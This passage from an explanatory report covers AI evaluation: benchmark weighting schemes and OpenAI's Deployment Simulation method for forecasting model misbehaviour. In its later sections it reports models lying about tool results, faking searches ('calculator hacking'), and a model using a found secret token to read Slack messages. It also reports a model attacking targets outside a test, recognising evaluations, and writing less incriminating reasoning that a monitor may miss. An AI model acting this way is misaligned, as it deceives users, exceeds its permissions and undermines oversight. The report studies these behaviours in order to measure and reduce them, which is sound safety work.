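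In a pilot with four models and 700 tasks, splitting roughly doubled the cost of running the agents but did not consistently change how many tasks they solved. The pilot had three runs per condition and no significance tests, so it could easily have missed a modest change. Slinko and colleagues have no automatic way to check a plan or a code review, so these requests are still missing. They found visibly different patterns in three public collections of coding sessions and conclude that no single mix is realistic for everyone.

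Weighting each part by how often it comes up in use estimates what users will experience. However, rare cases then have little effect on the overall score. If one question in a thousand is about doses, a model that gets all of them wrong loses only 0.1 percentage points. Testing a larger share of dose questions makes the dose score more precise, but after correcting for the oversampling, those questions still count for only a thousandth of the total.

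Weighting by usage also assumes that people will keep using a model as they do now. People learn which tasks a model does badly and stop giving it those tasks, which gradually disappear from the usage records. Suppose 10% of the hospital's questions are about doses, and staff stop asking them because A is unreliable. A's usage-weighted score then rises from 90.5% to 95%, although the model has not changed.

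### Weighting by jobs and economic value

Another approach is to weight tasks by the work people do, including work they don't yet give to AI. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared agent benchmarks with the US labour market in this way. Their team, from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, collected 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks and worked as follows:

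1. They built a map of work from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. One part divides work into 23 job families, then occupations, then tasks. The other divides it into skills, such as getting information or interacting with others.
2. They sampled 10,288 benchmark tasks, taking more from a benchmark only while new tasks kept adding new areas of work.
3. GPT-5 matched each task to every occupation and skill it involved. Two people checked 90 of the tasks, and agreement between them and the model was about 90%.
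4. For each area, they compared the number of matches with the number of workers and with total earnings (workers × median salary).

The matches cluster in computing and mathematics, which has only 7.6% of US employment. Several other areas have few matches, even though most of their work is digital and therefore open to agents:

| Area of work | Share of work that is digital | Share of 19,179 matches | Approximate number |
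|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% | 270 |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% | 130 |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% | 60 |

Skills show a similar pattern. Benchmarks concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when the researchers weight each skill by its importance in each job. Interacting with others, which matters in most jobs, gets little attention. Wang and colleagues suggest that benchmark builders favour tasks that are easy to specify and check. A benchmark with more tasks can also touch fewer areas of work. GDPval touches 47.8% of the work areas with 220 tasks, while SWE-bench touches 13.0% with 2,294.

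Wang and colleagues had to choose their own weights. They took 300 tasks from WebShop, which has 12,251, and all 300 from OfficeBench, so the two count about equally. Counting all 72,342 tasks would give different percentages. A shortage of legal tasks doesn't prove that agents are bad at legal work. Wang and colleagues accept that better programming could speed up other work, though they think programming tests miss much of what is specific to each field.

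An evaluator could reweight the benchmarks to match employment, but the legal score would then depend on about 60 matches. Wang and colleagues instead propose building new tests in neglected areas, with realistic tasks and with results reported at intermediate steps.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations, drawn from the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) then weighted those occupations by their sector's share of GDP and their share of employment within the sector. It had already priced each task as the expert's time multiplied by the median wage, so including wages in the weights would have favoured high-paid work twice.

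The choice of measure changed which work looked most suitable for AI. The model GLM 5.2 matched or beat human experts most often in personal care and service, but it produced the most net value per task in architecture and engineering. Each occupation had only five tasks, so the exact order is uncertain.

Economic weights need reliable links between test questions and sectors, but those links are often loose. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), which weights accuracy by each sector's GDP, describes its mapping as approximate. Wages are also a poor measure of the harm a mistake can do. Answering a question about a drug dose may save a pharmacist only a few minutes, but a wrong answer can kill a patient.

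### Weighting by difficulty

Two models may be equal on easy questions and far apart on hard ones, so their gap depends on how many hard questions a test has. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, put each question on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1, based on which models solve it. They treat a benchmark as a spread of questions along this scale and compare it with a target spread, such as the mix a buyer expects. Their main result is

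|lead on the benchmark − lead on the target mix| ≤ L × W.

W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the questions would have to move along the difficulty scale to turn the benchmark's spread into the target's. L is the fastest rate at which the gap between the two models changes with difficulty. The proof pairs each benchmark question with a point in the target spread. Within a pair, the gap can differ by at most L times the distance between the two points, and averaging over the pairs gives the bound. If one model's lead on the target mix is larger than L × W, that model also leads on the benchmark.

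Suppose W is 0.164, its value for the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, and the gap between two models changes by at most 50 points across the whole scale, so L is 0.5. The lead on the benchmark can then differ from the lead on the target mix by up to 8.2 points. A model that leads by 10 points on the target mix would still lead on the benchmark, but a 5-point lead could reverse.

When a buyer has no particular mix in mind, Sun and colleagues recommend an even spread across difficulties as the default. They prove that if one model is better on average and nobody knows at which difficulties, only an even spread is certain to show the full average lead. Any other spread puts less weight on some difficulties, and the lead might be at those difficulties. Of 25 popular benchmarks, 10 were at least 0.10 away from an even spread. The distances ranged from 0.036 for CORE-Bench Hard, an agent benchmark,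 to 0.178 for ScienceQA.

If a benchmark has no questions at some difficulties and a model improves only at those difficulties, the benchmark may not show the improvement, however many times it is rerun. AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, has a gap covering 18% of the difficulty scale. Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing questions to a chosen difficulty. Adding three of the rewritten questions to each of eight benchmarks cut the combined length of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

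The bound is hard to apply precisely, because L depends on how the models perform at every difficulty, which a buyer rarely knows. Each benchmark also has its own difficulty scale from 0 to 1, so an even spread of questions on an easy test still includes no truly hard ones. Questions also differ in ways other than difficulty. A question about a dose can be as hard as a routine one, so a perfect mix of difficulties could still leave out doses.

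### Weighting by severity

Severity weights multiply each error by the harm it does. For the hospital, B becomes the better choice when a dose error counts more than k times as much as a routine one, where

k = 0.12 × (1 − w)/w

and w is the share of questions about doses. At 10%, k is about 1.1, so almost any extra weight is enough. At 2% it is 5.9, and at 0.1% it is 120. The rarer the dangerous questions are, the more extreme the severity scale has to be to change the decision.

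Most scales don't give serious errors nearly enough weight for that. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) rates translation errors from 1 (a slight change in wording) to 4 (a substantial distortion) and adds up the ratings, so four slight changes can add as much to the total as one substantial distortion. If the hospital used a scale like this, a dose error could count at most four times as much as a routine one, and at 2% of use A would still win.

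Severity weights matter more when models make different kinds of error. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models on 10,000 questions and rated the severity of their errors from 0 to 4. Of the 210 pairs of models, 85 had error rates within 5 points of each other but clearly different mixes of mild and severe errors. In *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a small test of Saudi dialect and culture with 31 prompts and four models, GPT-5.6 made the fewest errors but did not come first, partly because some of its errors were severe.

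Weighting errors by severity can also lower a score. In one line of scanned text, *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026) counts six errors in 35 characters, a rate of 0.171. Most are easy for a reader to notice and correct, so the severity-weighted rate is 0.054. A language model rates the severity of each error, and the calculation assumes that its five levels are equally spaced, which readers need to know to interpret the result. Weighting medical errors would also require someone to state how many clumsy sentences are as bad as one dangerous dose, and many people would be reluctant to do that.

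### The worst slice and minimum scores

All these averages let a strong slice make up for a weak one. A worst-slice rule prevents this by giving each model the score of its weakest slice, which suits a buyer who must serve every group acceptably. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can match a country's overall opinions while misrepresenting every subgroup, if its errors cancel out. It recommends reporting both an average that counts each group equally and the error for the worst group, with uncertainty intervals for small groups.

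Optimizing for the worst-served group can make results slightly worse for others. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports that the preferred model differs between groups of LMArena prompts. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, the probability that the preference reversed between groups was 42% to 47%, mostly between English and other languages. Claude Opus 4 Thinking was stronger overall, but people writing in languages other than English preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash by a clear margin. The paper's method picks a mixture of models, each used a certain share of the time, instead of one winner. Raising the worst group's win rate meant using the models that did well there more often, which slightly lowered the win rate of the best-served groups.

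A harmonic mean falls between the average and the minimum, pulling the score towards the weakest slice. On the hospital's two slices, it gives A 65.5% and B 82.6%. In *PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark of 42 small models that read images, switching from an arithmetic to a harmonic mean moved some models by as many as 10 places in the ranking, although the overall order stayed very similar.

When a model is tested on many groups of questions, its lowest score depends partly on luck. If its true pass rate is 80% on each of 20 groups of 50 questions, its lowest group score will be about 69% on average. A rule requiring 70% in every group would reject this model nearly half the time. There also has to be a reason for choosing each group before anyone sees the scores, or people can search until they find a group that scores badly. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy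 GroupDRO* (2026) fixes 24 groups in advance by varying the language and framing of the same question and the apparent expertise of the person asking it. It then compares system prompts by how well the worst of these groups fares.

A minimum score can apply to single tasks as well as to slices. In FrontierCode, an answer that fails any "blocking" check scores zero, however good the rest is. Artificial Analysis's legal benchmark also gives zero to an answer that contains a material invention. Such rules are easy to explain, but they ignore differences above the minimum, and the result can depend on one or two questions. The hospital could require 70% on doses and then choose the model with the best usage-weighted score among those that pass. B scored 75% on 100 dose questions, which gives an interval of roughly 66% to 82%. The hospital would therefore need more dose questions to be confident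 that even B meets the requirement.

### How far weights move a ranking

Changing the weights matters most when two models have similar overall scores. Each percentage point of weight moved to doses reduces A's lead over B by 0.28 points, so a very small change is enough to eliminate it. A lead of 10 points would remain under most reasonable changes.

In several studies, changing the weights or the mix of questions moved some models but left the broad ranking intact. *StoreBench* (2026), in which agents run an online shop, compared three sets of weights for business results, reliability and continuity, and only the fifth and sixth of seven models swapped places. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), the same four of its models led under every rule for combining scores, but the order of the top three depended on the weights. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided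 Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) changed the mix of questions in five benchmarks. Overall rankings were stable, but on four of the five, models within a point of each other swapped places more often than chance would explain.

The top models on a leaderboard often have nearly equal scores, so the choice of weights can change which one ranks first. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) examined version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 4,576 models by their average score on six benchmarks. Across 10,000 random sets of weights, the leader changed in 38% of cases, and 23 different models reached first place. Even when the weights stayed close to equal, the leader changed in 12% of cases. The leader under equal weights ranked only 441st in mathematics.

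Part of this fragility came from double counting. BBH and MMLU-Pro ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. Each had a sixth of the weight, so whatever they both measure counted for a third of the total. Without MMLU-Pro, nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but the leader fell to fourth place and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. Sha and Zhao estimate that the six scores amount to about 1.7 independent measurements. They also found that the choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the choice of weights.

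Changing the weights helps little when two benchmarks are negatively correlated. If their scores have a correlation of ρ, a weighted sum can't have a correlation above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both. Among 188 well-known models, mathematics and MuSR, a reasoning test, had a correlation of −0.64, which gives a limit of 0.42. Across all 4,576 models the correlation was positive, because larger models tend to do better at both. A composite score may therefore help a buyer choose between small and large models but mislead one choosing among models of similar size.

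Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, describes a composite for a particular industry. Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, linked 452 public benchmarks to 41 work activities and those to 38 areas of banking. Each benchmark's weight is

discrimination × coverage × recency,

where discrimination is the spread of scores among the ten best recent models, coverage is the share of recent models with a score, and recency reflects how new those models are. Each runs from 0 to 1. A benchmark with 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 gets a weight of only 0.054, although it separates the best models well. The system compares models in pairs on every benchmark, and benchmarks with larger weights move their ratings more.

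The formula produced rankings similar to those from equal weights, with a correlation of about 0.91. Changes near the top matter more to a buyer. In the IT management ranking, using discrimination alone swapped the first two models and moved the eighth-place model to twelfth.

The formula has no term for how much a benchmark matters to a bank. A specialist test of regulatory compliance gets little weight because few developers run it, a limitation Hudson acknowledges. There is also double counting, since a general knowledge test such as MMLU can affect several activities. The 452 benchmarks have 1,750 links to activities, but seventeen activities, including negotiation and staff management, have no benchmark. Hudson therefore uses the scores only to draw up a shortlist, and recommends testing those models on the bank's own tasks.

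A buyer can undo the weights of an index if its publisher also releases the parts. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, lists category scores for Mistral Large 4 alongside its total of 26.0:

| Weights | Knowledge work | Coding | Science | General | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category score | 40.6 | 18.9 | 13.0 | 31.7 | |
| Published | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 26.0 |
| Office user | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 34.8 |
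| Programmer | 10% | 70% | 10% | 10% | 21.8 |

The new totals don't show whether Mistral Large 4 would move up or down the ranking, because an office user would also have to recalculate the other models' totals. Jung and colleagues built a tool that does this for LMArena. Users pick the kinds of prompt they care about, set the weights, and see how the ranking changes. In a study with ten practitioners, the tool seemed to help them choose models for their own needs. But a seller can also search for weights that put a favoured product first. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 23 models could have ranked first this way. Buyers can protect themselves by setting their weights before they look at the scores.

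## Can a test built from real conversations predict failures after release?

An evaluator can avoid choosing usage weights by drawing test questions from real use. In a random sample of the questions that hospital staff ask, dose questions appear about as often as they do on the wards, so the failure rate on the sample is a direct estimate of how often the model fails there.

An unreleased model has no users, so there are no conversations with it to sample. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published in June 2026 by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, instead uses conversations that people had with the previous model. The researchers used this method, called Deployment Simulation, to forecast how often models in the GPT-5 series would misbehave, then checked the forecasts against real use.

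### Replaying conversations with a new model

The method has five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet, and add any to the list.
4. Fix the grading instructions for every behaviour on the list. The share of new replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
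5. After the release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Most safety tests have nothing like the fifth step, because they produce scores, such as 94% on a set of difficult prompts, that later events can't contradict. A forecast of 12 harmful replies per 100,000 can turn out to be wrong.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation.

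The same grader marks the simulated and the real replies, so a consistent grading mistake would affect both and leave the forecast looking accurate. The check therefore measures how well the simulation predicts the graded rate of misbehaviour, which may differ from the true rate.

The sample also includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it leaves out business accounts, software that calls the models directly, and conversations with file attachments. A hospital would probably have a business account, and its staff might attach scanned prescriptions, so the hospital could learn little about its own error rates from OpenAI's forecasts. But if it already used model A, it could use model B to replay its own conversations and see what would change.

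### Predicting the direction of change

A release team first wants to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test that covers only disallowed content and is built from real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). With the other behaviours included, the simulation was right in 84% of cases.

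The two methods' predictions differed in only five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of these cases concerned extremism, where every model had scored 100% on the difficult prompts, so those scores predicted no change, which counted as a miss. This is a weakness of a test that has become too easy, but it is weak evidence against difficult prompts in general. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

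Smaller changes were harder to predict. Across all 27 combinations of release and type of disallowed content, predictions from the simulation were right 20 times and those from the difficult prompts 16 times.

### Predicting the rate

The simulation also forecasts the rate itself. OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

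Forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some behaviours are a hundred times more common than others in every release, so even a forecast that assumed no change between releases would also correlate well with the real rates.

Williams and colleagues therefore tested the simulation against exactly that assumption, using GPT-5.2's real rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4. These are some of the results, in flagged replies per 100,000:

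| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
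| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted lying about tools very well, a behavior that became three times as common. It predicted calculator hacking very poorly, with a forecast 21 times too low. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

To compare the two sets of forecasts, the researchers gave each forecast a penalty,

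penalty = −[r × ln p + (1 − r) × ln(1 − p)],

where p is the forecast rate and r the real one. The penalty is smallest when the two are equal. For rare behaviours it is dominated by the first term, so a forecast that is far too low for a fairly common behaviour costs the most. The simulation had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was slightly higher. Its gain on lying about tools almost exactly cancelled its loss on made-up facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference.

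The p-value was 0.66, which does not support the researchers' main hypothesis that simulation is more accurate than assuming the last release's rates. The Decoder's article *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* includes the 92% and 54% figures but not this comparison.

Williams and colleagues converted scores on the difficult prompts into predicted rates by fitting the relationship between test scores and real rates in three earlier models. Simulation gave better forecasts than the difficult prompts for six of nine kinds of disallowed content (p = 0.047).

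How much weight these p-values can bear depends partly on when OpenAI made its forecasts. It publicly registered the first ones on March 6, 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. The model was already in use by then, but no one on the team looked at the real rates until the next day.

After seeing the outcome, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes in the baselines. One was a typo that put GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts at 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting it made the simulation look worse, raising the p-value of the main comparison from 0.20 to 0.66. The March forecasts had given a p-value of 0.64, so no version clearly beat the baseline. Because the corrections came after the outcome, they don't treat the win over the difficult prompts as confirmed.

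They point out that the simulation predicted rates more accurately than the previous release's rates did for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The larger changes matter most to a release team, but nobody knows before the release which behaviours will change that much. Splitting them this way also favours the simulation, because assuming no change is bound to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less in the second.

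A team deciding whether to release a model has only forecasts of how it will behave. For eight behaviours, the forecast rate for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by at least 1.5-fold. Five of these behaviours changed in the forecast direction. The other three, harassment, made-up facts and calculator hacking, were forecast to become less common but became more common. It is safer to compare the forecast with a simulation of the old model than with the old model's real rates, because distortions that affect both simulations equally cancel out.

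### Changed traffic and imperfect replay

A forecast can be wrong because people send the new model different messages, or because the replay differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's:

forecast / real rate = (rate on old traffic / rate on new traffic) × (rate on new traffic / real rate)

Both rates in the "traffic" ratio on the right-hand side come from replays. This first ratio is the error from changed traffic, and the second is the error from imperfect replay. If one is 2 and the other is 0.5, they cancel and the forecast is right by luck.

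Imperfect replay caused most of the largest errors, including much of the error on calculator hacking. With a perfect replay, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because a developer can improve its own software more easily than it can predict its users. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product's, and they have since corrected this.

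Changes in traffic had only a small effect here, but they may matter more in future. These four models did broadly the same job, and a release that adds a new ability would probably attract new kinds of request. The rate of a typical behaviour also varied more from week to week while one model was in use than between successive models, although changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods and now think the most recent conversations would have been a better choice.

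An evaluator can measure the replay error before a release by replaying the current model's past conversations with that same model. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does this with GPT-5.5, the previous generation. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content, where most errors were within the range of chance, and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, where several were too large to be chance.

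OpenAI then forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three new models, by comparing its simulation with GPT-5.5's. It predicted that sexual content that breaks OpenAI's rules would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that harmful replies about mental health would fall by about as much. On the difficult prompts, Sol and GPT-5.5 scored almost the same for sexual content (0.948 and 0.944), so a team relying on those prompts would have expected no rise. OpenAI tested each change at a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these forecasts may be false alarms.

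The system card doesn't check the forecasts for GPT-5.5 that OpenAI made by replaying conversations with GPT-5.4. OpenAI says its pipeline had changed too much since then for a fair comparison, and that it will make such checks a priority in future. Until it does, outsiders can judge the method by the four releases in the original study, only one of which had blind forecasts. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomed the move from difficult prompts to real traffic but complained that changes in method made many measurements incompatible with those in earlier cards.

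### Finding new kinds of misbehaviour

The method's third step, searching for unknown problems, could have helped with a failure like GPT-4o's sycophancy, which OpenAI had no test for. The evidence that the search works is one retrospective case. Williams and colleagues ran their automated search on a simulation of the GPT-5.1 release after the fact, and it found calculator hacking, a behaviour that first appeared in that model. They know of no other new misalignment in ChatGPT conversations during the period.

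For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and a search of about 700,000 real conversations found none. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample. The researchers assumed that their search would catch anything that appeared at least ten times, but they have not measured how often it does. The method does not cover behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

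### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test would score well and then misbehave in use. Williams and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness in three ways. They asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether a complete record came from a test or from real use. They also had a monitor check the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test. A second monitor looked for metagaming, meaning any reasoning about how others will grade or oversee the model.

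| Source of the records | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

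Scheming here means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend, and reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly. GPT-5.2 recognized almost every record from these tests as a test, mostly from obvious features of their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

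The simulated conversations were hard to tell from real ones because everything in them except the last reply was real. Traditional tests could also use real conversations, and OpenAI already draws many of its tests from real traffic.

The numbers show that the simulation looks real to GPT-5.2, but not how much recognizing a test changes a model's behaviour. This effect also varies between tests. Knowing that a mathematics problem comes from AIME doesn't help a model unless it remembers the answer, but a model that recognizes a test of honesty could behave more honestly than it otherwise would.

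### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying a chat requires only the text of the conversation. An agent that edits files and runs commands may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on the state of a computer system that has since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the live system could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model play the part of the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with its coding agent, Codex. The simulator could consult:

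- the original record, so that an identical command could return an identical result,
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, on which it could run commands,
- a database of past tool calls and their results,
- read-only connections to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers had a judge, GPT-5.4, compare a real and a simulated ending to the same conversation and pick the real one. If the simulation were perfect, the judge would choose wrongly half the time. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% with all of them. The researchers had improved the instructions for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, and a different judge might detect differences that this one missed. When they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own records, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

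OpenAI has since used simulated tools to assess new models before employees work with them. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol predicted more severe misbehaviour than GPT-5.5 showed, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' use of the model. Some of the conversations used in that simulation came from an early version of Sol, which made the forecast easier.

In September 2026, OpenAI applied the method to its next model, Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with Sol on the same 54,218 coding tasks. A monitor rated any misbehaviour from 1 to 4, where 3 means something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one level 3 case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra found a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and Sol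 received 73. With 107 flags in total, a gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

The gap may still exaggerate the improvement. The monitor judges misbehaviour from the chain of thought, and OpenAI reports in the same document that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things there. Astra may therefore have fewer flags partly because the monitor failed to detect some of its misbehaviour.

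Astra also seemed to suspect more often than Sol that it was being tested. Its reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records, though those records came from several models and so are not a clean baseline. Comparing two simulations removes the effect of imperfect replay only if both models react to it in the same way, and these two apparently did not. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. Excluding those tasks does not account for suspicion that a model left out of its reasoning.

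OpenAI puts more weight on its realism test, in which the judge, Sol, mistook Astra's simulated record for the real one 42.6% of the time. That test measures how the finished record looks to Sol, so it doesn't show what Astra noticed while working. OpenAI also reports almost identical rates of metagaming in simulation and in real use.

Two outside organizations had the same problem with more artificial tests of Astra. The UK AI Security Institute gave it difficult hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every tool. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this affected Astra's actions.

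Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% to 50.6% of its records, depending on how much reasoning Apollo allowed. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence in either direction. The LessWrong commentary *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* goes further, suggesting that some of the behaviour OpenAI counts as better alignment may be a warning sign.

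### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI can replay its private conversations, so the obvious substitute for everyone else is WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Participants received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to the release of their anonymized chats.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models and compared the resulting rates of misbehavior with the real rates. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using recent private conversations. Using WildChat, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. That is useful to an outsider who has nothing better, but a weak basis for choosing between two similar models.

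*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 behaviours. A test built from WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, although nobody could have been looking for that behaviour when the conversations took place. Across all behaviours, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. An outsider could therefore distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but could seldom say whether a new model had doubled the rate.

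Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error rose most for concealed uncertainty, where the grader needs to see the model's private reasoning.

WildChat was much worse at predicting the six behaviours most closely connected with agents, such as misreporting the results of tools. Its raw errors were about 37 times as large for these as for the other behaviours. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting, so few include the situations in which such failures arise.

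Public conversations also let researchers compare models from different companies, which cannot see each other's traffic. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each reply showed any misaligned behaviour. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Anthropic's Petri, a tool in which a language model plays out long invented scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings put 53 of 55 pairs of models in the same order.

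This agreement is surprising, because one method uses ordinary chats and the other tries to elicit deception and sabotage. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also governs serious misbehaviour, or that Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary failures, such as making things up. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since an average over many scenarios will mostly reflect the failures that happen often. If it is right, neither ranking is much help in predicting which model is most likely to do something disastrous.

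There is also a possible conflict of interest, because OpenAI made both the judge and several of the models being judged. Replacing the judge with another OpenAI model, o3, hardly changed the ranking, but both judges might share a bias.

### The model and the system around it

Deployment Simulation makes the inputs realistic, but it still grades single replies. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that claims about how a product will behave need evidence about the whole product. They write its behaviour as

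B = f(M, S, C),

where M is the model, S is the "scaffolding" around it (instructions, memory, tools and user interface), and C is the context, including the users, the task and the people who supervise it.

Two clinics could use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. In the first, the model answers directly, while in the second it must ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. Because both clinics use the same model, testing the model alone cannot show that the second clinic's system is safer.

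Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish four levels of evidence: the model itself, its replies to fixed inputs, its interaction with a user over several turns, and its deployment in an organization. They had two trained coders examine 16 benchmarks for features of interaction. None scored whether the model helps users check its answers, for example by pointing out what it is unsure of. Only one even partly scored whether the model lets users steer how it works.

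The researchers chose the features from studies of how people work with computers, and they accept that a different list would give different results. The finding about checking is still relevant to the hospital, because a nurse can catch a wrong dose more easily if the model names its source. A benchmark that scores only correct answers doesn't measure whether it does.

They also tested whether scaffolding affects models differently. Three models each produced 60 conversations, about 15 under each of four kinds of instructions, and coders rated how well the replies helped users to verify them, on a scale from 0 to 2. Instructions to support verification raised Claude Opus 4.7 from 0.42 to 2.00, while GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 under all the instructions. A ranking of the models without those instructions would therefore not predict the ranking with them. The experiment was small, and instructions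 are the easiest kind of scaffolding to test. A buyer could run such a test in an afternoon, so the result is a better argument for testing the exact set-up in advance than for waiting for evidence from real use.

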